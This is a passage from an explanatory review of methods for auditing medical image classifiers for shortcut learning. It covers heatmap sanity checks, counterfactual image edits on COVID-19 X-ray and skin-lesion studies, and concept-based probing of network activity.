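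The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed almost the same even when the network consisted of random numbers. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines objects without using any network. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After the team randomised several layers, the positive and negative values no longer matched the originals, but the outline of a bird was still visible, so someone judging by eye could have taken the map for a real explanation.

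A heatmap method that fails these tests is no use in an audit. Passing them is only a minimum requirement, because a heatmap can depend on the network and still mark the wrong region.

### Comparison with radiologists

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2021), Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared heatmaps from seven methods with radiologists' outlines of ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. They applied the methods to networks trained on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and a separate group marked the same X-rays to show how closely experts agree. A heatmap scored a hit if its brightest point fell inside the pair's outline.

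Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven heatmap methods, but its hit rate was on average 29.4% lower than the radiologists', and 65.9% lower for lung lesions. The gap tended to be largest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places.

When a heatmap misses the area that radiologists marked, either the heatmap or the network could be at fault, as Saporta and colleagues note. For medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the network had an AUROC of 0.969, but the heatmap's hit rate was only 0.357. If the network was detecting these patients from something else in the image, a faithful heatmap should miss the device. Agreement with radiologists therefore measures how plausible a heatmap is, not how faithfully it shows what the network used.

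### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

An auditor would most like heatmaps to reveal shortcuts that nobody has thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether they can by planting shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in pictures of dogs. In one version, they added a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. In others, they used a striped pattern or blurred the background. To confirm that a network had learned a shortcut, they added it to new images and required the network to change its answer to the linked class more than 85% of the time. They also trained normal networks, which did so less than 10% of the time.

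The first problem was false alarms. The table shows how closely heatmaps of tagged X-rays resembled a map marking only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical and unrelated pictures score close to 0.

| Method | Hand, network uses tag | Hand, normal network | Knee, network uses tag | Knee, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
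| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The heatmaps marked the tag when the network used it, but they also marked it to a considerable extent when the network did not. On the dog pictures, the gradient maps resembled the tag slightly more for the normal network (0.76) than for the network that relied on the tag (0.71). No method reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew it was there.

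An auditor who doesn't suspect the tag may also look only at X-rays without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks' heatmaps on such images and concluded that the maps would not reveal the shortcut. This conclusion is questionable because, for three of the four methods, the similarity on X-rays was only 0.32 to 0.39, which they class as weak. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, but it also compares explanations from networks with and without the shortcut. An auditor usually has no copy of the network without the shortcut, and a difference between two sets of maps doesn't identify its cause.

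The 2022 study also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend networks that identify dog breeds. Without a warning about shortcuts, participants gave flawed networks a median of 4 when they saw only the predictions and 3 when they also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. The heatmaps made them more cautious, but not enough to reject the networks. Among participants who were warned, the median with heatmaps was still 3.

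### Conspicuous objects attract attention on the map

The false alarms may occur partly because many heatmap methods respond to anything conspicuous. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell 4,800 pictures of cats from 4,800 of dogs under three conditions. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had one, so the watermark did not help distinguish cats from dogs. In the third, no picture had one.

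We know the networks trained under the first condition used the watermark because their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer indicated the animal. Clark and colleagues then made heatmaps with five methods, including Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP. On watermarked pictures, the watermarked area got about twice the average importance under all three conditions. Whether a picture had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%.

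The third condition is weaker evidence against the heatmap methods than it looks. Networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse on watermarked images, so the watermark was affecting their output and a heatmap should mark it. The second condition is stronger evidence, because its networks performed almost equally well with and without watermarks, yet their heatmaps looked much like those of the networks that had learned the shortcut.

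If a heatmap marks the metal token in the corner of an X-ray, the network may be using the token, or the heatmap may mark it only because it is bright and sharp-edged. But Clark and colleagues used photographs of animals, not medical images. Neither their study nor the 2022 planted-shortcut study tested Grad-CAM, so these results don't show how prone Grad-CAM is to the same error.

### Can a heatmap show that a diagnosis is wrong?

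Some hospitals might instead display a heatmap beside each diagnosis so that staff notice when the marked region makes no sense. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether heatmaps contain the information needed for this. They trained two networks on chest X-rays from the NIH: DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches. They tested both on 21,834 other NIH X-rays, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network checked every X-ray for up to 12 findings and made 303,768 decisions in total.

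The networks made many errors that a useful warning sign could have caught. Between 47% and 66% of the findings they flagged were false positives, depending on the network and the site. Decision thresholds chosen at the NIH also worked badly elsewhere. At Stanford, DenseNet-121 detected less than 1% of the cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs), although it still ranked patients reasonably well by how likely they were to have it.

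Chapagai and colleagues first repeated the comparison with radiologists on 520 findings from Stanford. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outlined area for 57.5% of findings with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with the transformer. The radiologists' rate was 88.8%.

For the main test, they divided the share of each heatmap that lay on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. If 80% of the heatmap falls on a chest that fills half of the image, the score is 1.6, while a heatmap spread evenly over the image scores 1. They then checked whether this score separated correct flags from false ones, and compared it with the network's confidence, meaning how far its output was above the decision threshold. The table gives the results for DenseNet-121 with Grad-CAM. Here the AUROC measures how well each score ranks correct flags above false ones.

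| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, heatmap's position | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| AUROC, network's confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Change from adding the heatmap to a confidence-based detector | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |

For the transformer, the heatmap's position was close to chance at all three sites. Chapagai and colleagues ruled out a gain of more than 0.011 from adding the heatmap to the detector, for either network at any site.

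Adding the heatmap made the DenseNet-121 detector worse in Hanoi because the relationship it had learned at the NIH was reversed there. At the NIH, once the detector had taken confidence into account, flags whose heatmaps lay more squarely on the chest were slightly more likely to be wrong, whereas in Hanoi they were more likely to be right. LIME and SHAP maps showed a similar change between the two sites. Much of the change probably came from differences in which findings the network flagged and how often each was wrong, since within single findings the heatmap was close to chance at predicting errors at both sites. The NIH labels were also less reliable, because software had extracted them from written reports.

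Refitting the detector with labelled cases from each hospital did not help it recognise false positives, but it improved detection of missed findings at Stanford by 0.03 for DenseNet-121 and 0.05 for the transformer. Confidence was a more practical guide than the heatmaps. In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's flags were false. Keeping the more confident half reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred heatmaps reduced it to 50.3%.

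The result makes sense given how Grad-CAM works. In the invented example, the weighted sums add up to 2.5. For DenseNet-121 and other networks that average their feature maps just before the output, that total always equals the diagnosis score minus a constant. The heatmap shows how the score is spread over the image, so it can't independently check whether the score is right. A false positive with a high score therefore also has strong apparent evidence in the heatmap, usually in the chest.

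### Why one bad result does not rule out the other use

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a heatmap can single out a wrong answer, which is different from finding a shortcut across many images. For example, the pneumonia model that relied on a printed P flagged all 260 of hospital A's films that had a P, and 80 of those flags were wrong. A faithful heatmap would mark the P on all of them, so it could not separate the 80 errors from the 180 correct answers. But an auditor who looked at 20 of these heatmaps would probably spot the shortcut.

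Conversely, a network that relies on chest drains would score well on the measure Chapagai and colleagues used, because its heatmaps would be centred on the chest. Their study also had no human readers, so it can't show what a radiologist might notice in a heatmap beyond its position.

### Comparing heatmaps across networks

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes OSCAR, a method that looks for a pattern across a whole set of images. It needs three networks: the one under audit, a reference network trained for the same task on balanced data, and a network trained to predict a suspected attribute such as sex. OSCAR makes heatmaps of the same test images for all three, divides each into regions and ranks the regions by importance. For each network, it then takes each region's median rank across all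 images. It calculates how closely the audited network's ranking correlates with the attribute network's, after removing what the reference network's ranking already explains. A high correlation suggests that the audited network is using evidence of the attribute.

To test OSCAR on chest X-rays, Achara and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 images to detect fluid around the lungs. Nearly all the patients with fluid were women, and nearly all those without it were men. The correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for one type of network and 0.76 to 0.80 for another. As they added more men with fluid and women without it, the correlation fell towards zero. In a similar test with brain scans and Alzheimer's disease, the correlation was 0.89.

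The regions behind the correlation were scattered across the X-rays, so someone inspecting heatmaps one at a time would have had little to notice. OSCAR should also be less vulnerable to conspicuous objects than a single heatmap, because a bright token would tend to raise the same region in all three rankings, and the reference network would then cancel much of its effect.

The experiment also supports the earlier caution about networks that contain information about race. Sex could be predicted almost as well from the internal activity of the balanced X-ray network (AUROC 0.909) as from that of the most biased one (0.924), although the balanced network relied on sex far less.

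OSCAR can find only shortcuts that someone already suspects, because the auditor has to name the attribute and have it recorded for every training image. The images must also be aligned so that each region covers roughly the same anatomy. A hospital that bought a finished model would seldom have the training data to build the other two networks. Locating the shortcut also did not make it easy to remove. When Achara and colleagues reduced the influence of the suspect regions on the X-rays, accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 25.9% to 30.3% in one network and fell slightly in the other.

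### How an auditor can use heatmaps

Heatmaps are best at showing where a model may be relying on visible features in unexpected parts of an image. An auditor can go through the maps for a few hundred confident predictions, both right and wrong, and list any bright region that has no medical reason to matter. Software can speed up the search by clustering similar heatmaps. Auditors checking COVID-19 X-ray models used heatmaps this way, alongside altered images.

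Heatmaps can also help an auditor check for a suspected shortcut, if the auditor chooses the right images. The 2022 planted-shortcut study advises using images that contain the suspected feature and making the heatmap for the diagnosis linked to it. Because heatmaps gave false alarms in that study, the auditor should also make them for a network known not to use the feature, if one exists. If the feature is just as bright on those maps, the heatmaps are not evidence of a shortcut, and the auditor has to change the feature in the images and see whether the diagnosis changes.

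## Testing a suspected criterion by altering the image

If a heatmap suggests that a model relies on, for example, the metal token in the corner of an X-ray, an auditor can test this with a counterfactual image, a copy of the X-ray in which only the token is changed.

### How the test works

The auditor compares the model's output for the original image, p, with its output for the altered copy, p′, and calculates the difference in log-odds:

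Δ = log(p′ / (1 − p′)) − log(p / (1 − p))

Plain probabilities would hide many effects, because networks often give outputs very close to 0 or 1. A rise from 0.1% to 1% looks much smaller than one from 50% to 91%, but both raise the log-odds by 2.3.

The auditor also needs control edits of the same size, because a change in the output doesn't prove that the token matters. Almost any edit can change a network's output, since a pasted patch adds edges and covers whatever was underneath.

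In an invented example, a network gives a healthy patient's film a 5% probability of pneumonia. The auditor pastes a printed P from another patient's film onto a copy of this one. As controls, the auditor makes 199 more copies and pastes onto each a random patch from the other patient's film, the same size as the P.

| Edit | Output | Log-odds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | −2.94 | |
| Printed P | 60% | 0.41 | +3.35 |
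| Typical control patch | 6% | −2.75 | +0.19 |
| Control patch with the largest effect | 65% | 0.62 | +3.56 |

One control patch raised the output more than the P did, perhaps because it put hazy lung over clear lung. To allow for such cases, auditors can calculate an empirical p-value, (r + 1) / (n + 1), where n is the number of control edits and r is the number that had a larger effect. Here the p-value is 2/200, or 1%, so the P's effect is unlikely to come from pasting alone.

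This result applies to one film, so the auditor should repeat the test on a random sample and also remove the P from films that have one. The network may still be using the P even if removing it doesn't change the answer, because the network may also be able to recognise the portable scanner from the film's graininess.

### COVID-19 X-rays: markers and shoulders

Early in the pandemic, several research groups published networks that appeared to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays almost perfectly. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington audited networks of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They had noticed that six of the published studies took their positive films mostly from journal articles and websites, and their negative films from older hospital collections. As with Mount Sinai and the NIH, a network could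 therefore do well by recognising a film's source, for example from the style of lettering.

*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) gives the fullest account of the audit. The team imitated the published studies by combining 112,120 negative films from the NIH with 408 films from an online collection, about three-quarters of which were positive. It built a second dataset from 96,270 negative films from one Spanish hospital and 1,596 positive films from several hospitals in the same region.

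A network trained on the first dataset had an AUROC of 0.992 on held-out films from that dataset but only 0.76 on the second. For a network trained on the second dataset, the AUROC fell from 0.995 on its own dataset to 0.70 on the first. Nine other network designs, including three that other groups had built for COVID-19, also did much worse on outside data.

The team considered whether the fall came from differences in how COVID-19 cases were selected. Journals may prefer to print X-rays with obvious signs of the disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and so included infected patients whose lungs looked normal. But the fall remained when the team counted as positive only the Spanish X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

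The developers of several earlier networks had published heatmaps for only one to three films each and reported no shortcuts. The team looked at heatmaps for many more films. These sometimes marked the lungs, but they also often marked the letters that show left and right, arrows, the edges of the image and the shoulders. To check that the heatmaps showed what the network relied on, the team replaced the 10% of pixels ranked highest in each of 100 films. This changed the output more than replacing the same number of random pixels.

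The team also trained a pair of image generators, one to make negative films look positive and the other to do the reverse. Each generator learned by competing with a second network, which was learning to tell real films from generated ones. A film that was converted and then converted back also had to roughly match the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes. The generators changed how hazy the lungs looked, as real disease would, but they also changed the letters and the brightness of the borders.

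These generators learned only from the films, so their changes show how the two sources differ but not necessarily what the COVID-19 networks use. To check this, the team ran the networks on the converted films. The AUROC fell from above 0.99 to 0.14 in one dataset and 0.11 in the other, so the networks now usually ranked the films in the wrong order. The generators must have changed most of what the networks relied on.

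Finally, the team edited the suspected features. It swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative film. In another negative film, it copied the shoulders into the top corners, where they tend to be in positive films. For each edit, it made 1,000 control edits with random patches of the same size. The probabilities and the counts in the last column are calculated from the published log-odds and p-values.

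| Edit | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability before | Probability after | Controls with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film given the negative film's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative film given the positive film's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | 0.0001% | 50% | 4 of 1,000 |
| Negative film with the shoulders moved up | −11.24 | −4.77 | 0.001% | 0.8% | 4 of 1,000 |

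Replacing the marker on the negative film raised the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 from one in a million to 50%, although the patient's lungs were the same. The other two edits would not have changed the diagnosis at a 50% threshold, but they still matter because a network can add up several small irrelevant cues.

These films could have been unusual, so the team repeated both tests on random samples of 20 films. In every film, the suspected feature had a larger effect than the average control patch.

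The team cropped the films to their central 75%, which cut off the lettered markers, and retrained the networks. The retrained networks did no better on outside data. DeGrave suggests that they switched to other cues, such as the size of the lungs relative to the image.

The team got a larger improvement from better data, by training a network on positive and negative films from the same Spanish hospitals over the same period. This training set had about a twentieth as many films as the second dataset, but the network's AUROC on the first dataset was 0.80 instead of 0.70. The network scored about the same on held-out films from its own dataset, so internal testing no longer overstated its performance.

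The team concludes that only a minority of the original networks' performance came from signs of disease, because about half of it disappeared on outside data and shortcuts common to both datasets probably account for some of the rest. For example, men were more likely to be positive in both datasets, and networks could identify a patient's sex from the films almost perfectly. The conclusion is plausible, but the team didn't measure how much each cue contributed.

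### Coloured patches in skin images

Some photographs of skin lesions include a coloured patch for colour calibration. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer*, found such patches in 46% of the 19,298 benign images they took from a large public archive, but in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. They trained a standard network on these images and tested it by removing and adding patches.

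To remove a patch, the researchers used inpainting, in which a generator fills a hole in an image to match its surroundings. They trained the generator only on images without patches, so that it would fill the holes with skin. To add a patch, they cut one out of a benign image and pasted it beside a malignant lesion, leaving out cases where the patch covered part of the lesion. They then removed the patches from the training images, retrained the network and repeated the tests.

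| Test images | Measure | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, with patch | Specificity | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Benign, patch removed | Specificity | 0.788 | 0.993 |
| Malignant, without patch | Sensitivity | 0.886 | 0.839 |
| Malignant, patch added | Sensitivity | 0.191 | 0.512 |

With a patch beside the lesion, the original network missed about four in five cancers. Two control tests make it unlikely that the editing itself caused these misses. Inpainting random areas of images without patches lowered sensitivity only from 0.902 to 0.870. Inpainting the area that an added patch would have covered also had little effect, so the patches had not simply hidden something important.

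The retrained network had learned from images without patches, yet adding patches still made it miss about another third of all cancers. Nauta and colleagues suggest that it was responding unpredictably to an unfamiliar object. If so, an auditor who tested only this network by adding patches could wrongly conclude that it had learned the shortcut. Removing patches is a clearer test because it leaves an image of ordinary skin, and doing so hardly changed the retrained network's specificity.

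The random inpainting revealed another possible shortcut. In a few images, the predicted probability of cancer dropped when the generator painted over ruler marks, which are more common in the archive's malignant images.

### Generated skin images that doctors describe

A patch is easy to cut out, but the colours and pigment patterns of a skin lesion overlap. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used image generators to deal with this in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023). They audited five classifiers on the task of distinguishing melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it:

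- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic network;
- ModelDerm, an academic network with a later version approved for use in Europe;
- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, two smartphone apps;
- SIIM-ISIC, a smaller imitation of the winner of a 2020 competition.

For each classifier, they trained generators to alter real images until the classifier gave a chosen output. Training minimised the sum of three errors:

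L = L_real + 3 L_rec + L_target

L_real is high if a second network rates the altered image as artificial, L_rec if the generator cannot turn the altered image back into the original, and L_target if the classifier's output is far from the chosen one. The method's inventors suggested a weight of 100 for L_rec. The team lowered it to 3 to make the changes visible, which also gave the generators more freedom to change the image.

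The generators made two versions of each image, one that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. Two dermatologists then described how the versions differed, without knowing how each had been classified or by which classifier. The main analysis used 192 original images, of which 92 were ordinary photographs and 100 were dermoscopic, taken through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of skin.

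| Feature | Effect on the classifiers | Medical relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards melanoma, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Dermatologists use it |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards melanoma | Dermatologists use it |
| Irregular network of pigment | Towards melanoma in DeepDerm and both apps, on dermoscopic images | Dermatologists use it |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Direction depends on the classifier | May indicate sun damage, a risk factor, but not in diagnostic guidelines |
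| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually towards benign on dermoscopic images | May only suggest where on the body the lesion is |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Towards benign in DeepDerm and melanoma in Scanoma | Probably lighting or camera settings |
| Darker surrounding skin | Towards melanoma on ordinary photographs | Unclear: could reflect shadow, lighting or skin tone |

Lesion darkness was the most common difference for every classifier, so they all relied at least partly on a feature that dermatologists use. ModelDerm's response to darkness was reversed on dermoscopic images, possibly because its developers had trained it only on ordinary photographs.

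Sound criteria did not guarantee accuracy. Scanoma's results matched the dermatologists' views most closely on which version of an image looked more malignant, but other classifiers detected melanoma better. None of the five did well on the only test collection that definitely contained none of their training images.

The table shows the direction of each effect but not its size. The dermatologists might notice a large change that hardly affected a classifier and miss a subtle one that affected it strongly. They generally agreed on which features differed, but not on how often they did. The method also does not show how features act together, and the generators may be poor at changing a lesion's size or shape.

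To confirm one of the findings, DeGrave and colleagues changed the colour of 20,260 dermoscopic images with a mathematical formula instead of a generator. Pinker images again shifted DeepDerm's output towards benign and Scanoma's towards melanoma, so a patient's result could depend on the lighting. The largest average change in any classifier's output was 0.17, for DeepDerm.

Changing the brightness of the photographs did not settle the more worrying question of skin tone, because the results depended on which formula was used.

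### Adding diseases to real chest X-rays

*RoentMod* describes a tool that edits a real chest X-ray according to a written prompt such as "hernia". The tool adds random noise to the image, then removes the noise with a generator trained to produce X-rays from text. It adds only a limited amount of noise, so much of the patient's anatomy remains. Its developers built it from two existing models without further training.

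A radiologist and a trainee each examined 400 edited films. These came from 100 X-rays with no recorded abnormality, each edited with eight different prompts. The readers judged 93% of the films realistic. For six of the prompts, they saw the requested finding in 89% to 99% of films. The developers dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, because the readers saw them in only 76% and 70% of films.

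The 93% figure has no baseline because the developers did not mix in any unedited films. The readers might have called some real films unrealistic, or been too lenient with all of them. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a study of generated retinal images, included this comparison and found that eye specialists could hardly tell the generated images from real ones.

The developers then used the tool to test four published networks, each of which gives a score for several diseases. They added one finding to a normal film and checked whether the scores for the other diseases rose. To compare networks that used different scales, they expressed each score as a percentile of that network's scores for all films.

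All four networks responded to findings other than the one each score was meant to measure. In Google's ELIXR-B, the scores for pneumonia and oedema rose most, by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+, a more recent network trained on several hospitals' films, did best, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for all the other findings by 20 to 58 points. The developers suggest that the networks partly detect whether a patient is generally ill.

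A network that raised its score for an enlarged heart on a film edited to show a different finding may sometimes have been right, because the readers often saw an enlarged heart in those films. They saw one in 92% of films edited to show oedema and in 35% to 50% of the rest. Adding oedema also changed the hernia scores, but this explanation fits those changes less well because a hernia has no obvious connection with oedema.

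The developers next trained a new network on 65,315 real NIH films and 136,000 generated ones, and compared it with an existing network trained only on real NIH films. The table gives each network's AUROC, with the existing network first.

| Finding | NIH | PadChest (Spain) | CheXpert (Stanford) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.93 → 0.96 | 0.89 → 0.91 | 0.74 → 0.81 |
| Oedema | 0.77 → 0.96 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0.72 → 0.77 |
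| Fluid around the lungs | 0.89 → 0.94 | 0.84 → 0.85 | 0.83 → 0.86 |
| Pneumonia | 0.74 → 0.80 | 0.67 → 0.69 | 0.54 → 0.57 |
| Hernia | 0.88 → 0.99 | 0.80 → 0.91 | not tested |
| Lung mass | 0.83 → 0.89 | 0.86 → 0.85 | 0.58 → 0.59 |

Most of the gains outside the NIH were small, and fewer shortcuts may not be their only cause. The existing network came from another group and may have differed from the new one in other ways. The generator was also trained on films from a Boston hospital, so the new network benefited indirectly from a second hospital's data. Ark+, which was trained on more real films than the new network, still did better on five of the six findings in Spain.

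The retrained network responded much less to unrelated findings, but it tended to make the opposite error, scoring other diseases too low when one was present. This happened because each prompt had added only one finding, whereas a real patient with fluid around the lungs may well have pneumonia too.

### When a generator changes more than it should

The enlarged hearts show the main weakness of generated counterfactuals. If an edit changes two things, the auditor can't tell which affected the network. Generators learn from the same kind of data as the networks being audited, so they can pick up the same associations. If films with chest drains usually show a collapsed lung, a generator used to add a drain may also add some collapse.

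Researchers can look for unwanted changes by having experts list everything that differs between the edited and original X-rays, as the *RoentMod* readers did. They can also measure how similar the two are. *RoentMod* compared its edited X-rays with real follow-up X-rays of patients who had developed the same disease within two years. The edited X-rays were closer to the originals than the follow-ups were by one measure but further away by another, so the comparison did not settle how well the tool preserves anatomy.

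Researchers can also plant a shortcut in the training images and check whether the generator reveals it. *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis* describes a test in which researchers printed the word PNEUMONIA in the top left corner of every abnormal training image. When they asked for abnormal versions of normal images, their generator changed only that corner, though real shortcuts are rarely so easy to separate from the rest of the image.

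The skin-image team found that the original version of its method could change features that the classifier ignored. In that version, the second network compared altered images only with real images that got a similar output from the classifier, which encouraged the generator to copy anything typical of those images, whether or not it affected the output. The team fixed this by comparing altered images with real images of every kind. It also compared each "benign" version with a "malignant" one from the same generator, so that any flaw common to both would not show up as a difference.

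However, *RoentMod* acknowledges that its edits may include subtle changes that experts cannot see but that affect a network. An auditor could test for this by having the generator reproduce an image unchanged, then checking whether the network's output changes. It is safer still to repeat the test with an edit made without a generator, as in the colour experiment. But nobody can yet reliably add or remove some features by hand, such as an irregular pigment network, so the auditor still has to depend on the generator for those.

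## Finding concepts inside an image model and removing wrong ones

When a feature is hard to edit in an image, auditors can look for it in the network's internal activity instead. Each layer of the network turns the image into a list of numbers. A concept is a property people can name, such as "chest drain present". Once auditors know which pattern of numbers goes with a concept, they can test whether the diagnosis depends on that concept, and sometimes remove the dependence.

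### Locating a concept

Been Kim and colleagues introduced the standard method in 2018. It has four steps:

1. Collect images with the concept and images without it. As Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain, the images should usually share one diagnosis, or the difference between the two groups will include the disease.
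2. Run the images through the network and record one layer's activity, a(x), for each image x.
3. Fit a linear boundary between the two groups. The direction at right angles to it, v, is the concept direction.
4. Measure how the diagnosis score changes when the activity moves a small step along v.

The fourth step uses a gradient, as many heatmaps do, but with respect to the layer's activity instead of the pixels:

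sensitivity(x) = ∇f(a(x)) · v

Here f is the part of the network that turns this layer's activity into the score. A positive sensitivity means that more of the concept would raise the score. To summarise many images, researchers calculate the share with a positive sensitivity:

TCAV = (images with the concept where sensitivity > 0) / (all images with the concept)

They take a share near 0.5 to mean that the model doesn't rely on the concept. The share doesn't reflect the size of the effect, so it is 1 whether the sensitivity in every image is 0.001 or 5.

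The fitted boundary can also mislead. In an invented example, a layer has two numbers. The first is the film's brightness, plus 1 if the film shows a drain. The second is the brightness alone. Subtracting the second from the first identifies drains perfectly, so the concept direction is (0.71, −0.71). If the diagnosis score depends only on the second number, its gradient is (0, 1) and the sensitivity is −0.71. An auditor would conclude that drains lower the score, but adding a drain changes only the first number, which doesn't affect the score.

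A safer direction is the average activity for images with the concept minus the average for images without it. In the example, if both groups are equally bright on average, this direction is (1, 0) and the sensitivity is correctly zero. Pahde and colleagues recommend this kind of direction for repairing a network, and the fitted boundary for recognising images that contain the concept.

How well a concept can be detected also depends on the layer. In one of their networks, an early layer identified chest X-rays showing pacemakers with an AUROC of 0.70, while a later layer reached 0.98. Ranking X-rays by their activity along the concept direction also revealed unlabelled pacemakers.

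### Finding concepts that nobody listed

An auditor can use this method only for concepts that someone has thought of. Software can help find others by making a heatmap for every image with a given diagnosis and clustering the similar heatmaps. A person then decides whether each cluster shares a medical sign or an artefact.

Pahde and colleagues added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, around some of the melanomas in a set of skin images. When they clustered the heatmaps, these images formed a clear group, but images with rulers did not, because a ruler can lie anywhere in the picture. The team found the rulers by clustering importance scores for the network's internal units instead of for the image's pixels. This also revealed plasters beside harmless moles, and pacemakers in X-rays labelled as showing an enlarged heart.

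A shortcut can be too common to stand out as an outlier. When the team added static to half of the heart tracings from patients with thickened heart muscle, those tracings looked like a normal group. Delzer and Bender got no usable groups for four of their nine datasets, including one of tumour slides. Some of the others took so much tuning that the researchers doubt someone who did not already know the shortcut would have found it.

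Image-text models, which learn from captioned pictures to score how well a phrase describes an image, can help to name what a network has learned. MONET, published by Chanwoo Kim and colleagues in 2024, uses these scores to label images with concepts, then checks which concepts correlate with the audited model's output. It does not need access to the model's internal activity, so an auditor can use it on a commercial product.

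*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out a weakness of this approach. Suppose a pneumonia model bases its output only on the lungs, and the auditor's X-rays come from a hospital where a printed marker usually accompanies pneumonia. The marker will correlate with the model's output even though the model doesn't use it.

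Their own method, Visual Concept Ranking, takes a long list of words, such as the 20,000 most common in English plus some dermatological terms, and finds a concept direction inside the model for each. It then ranks the words by how strongly the model's answer, such as "malignant", responds to their directions on average. With so many words, some will appear to matter by chance, so the method divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of words.

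The team tested Visual Concept Ranking on a model trained with pictures of simple shapes. They designed one test to mislead correlation methods. In its audit images, a label appeared with a feature that had counted against that label in training. Visual Concept Ranking got the direction of the feature's effect right in 92% of 60 trials, compared with 18% for a correlation method similar to MONET. Both kinds of method worked well when the audit images resembled the training images. Visual Concept Ranking failed on concepts of position, such as left and right, which heatmaps show easily.

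Janizek and colleagues then studied skin lesions. An earlier study had found that adding worked examples to the prompt made GPT-4o better at recognising malignant lesions on darker skin but worse on lighter skin. Visual Concept Ranking needs gradients, which OpenAI does not provide, so the team examined an open model with a similar pattern. They used the method to find visual features that might be influencing the answers, then checked those features by altering images.

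A sparse autoencoder can find concepts without a word list. It is a second network that learns to reconstruct the image model's activity from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. A single unit in an ordinary network may respond to several unrelated things, but limiting how many features are used at once encourages each feature to represent just one.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the activity of RAD-DINO, a chest X-ray network. The autoencoder had 12,288 features, 64 of which could be active at once. They kept the 120 features that best separated films with and without a pneumothorax, then asked a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to rate how suspicious each one was. It flagged 24 features when asked about tubes and wires, and 38 when asked more generally for cues that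 are not evidence of a pneumothorax. The 38 included drains, heart-monitor leads, printed text and the borders of the image. The flagged features help separate the two groups of films, but they may not affect a model's diagnosis.

### At which layers do shortcuts appear?

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of real shortcuts at different depths of MedCLIP, a medical image-text model. They attached 17 probes to its image network, each a simple classifier that predicts a disease from the activity at one depth. They then compared each probe's confidence, meaning how far its probabilities were from 0.5, between groups of films.

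On the NIH films, confidence for pneumothorax stayed low through the first 13 blocks of the network and then rose. Among films without a pneumothorax, it rose more if the film showed a drain. On films from a Spanish hospital, confidence rose much earlier, which the team thinks could reflect noise from different scanners. Both results fit an earlier experiment with planted shortcuts, in which small objects affected late layers and noise across the whole image affected early ones.

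The evidence is weak, though, because confidence also rose late for pneumothorax films without drains, so the probes may have been recognising the disease. The Spanish test films included only four pneumothorax cases from one of the two scanners, whose films also carry a printed R. The drain labels were also unreliable. Three of the five films the team inspected had a drain but were labelled as having none. The final probe's AUROC was 0.840 on films with drains and 0.812 on films without, a much smaller gap than Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found in an older network.

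### Repairing a network in four steps

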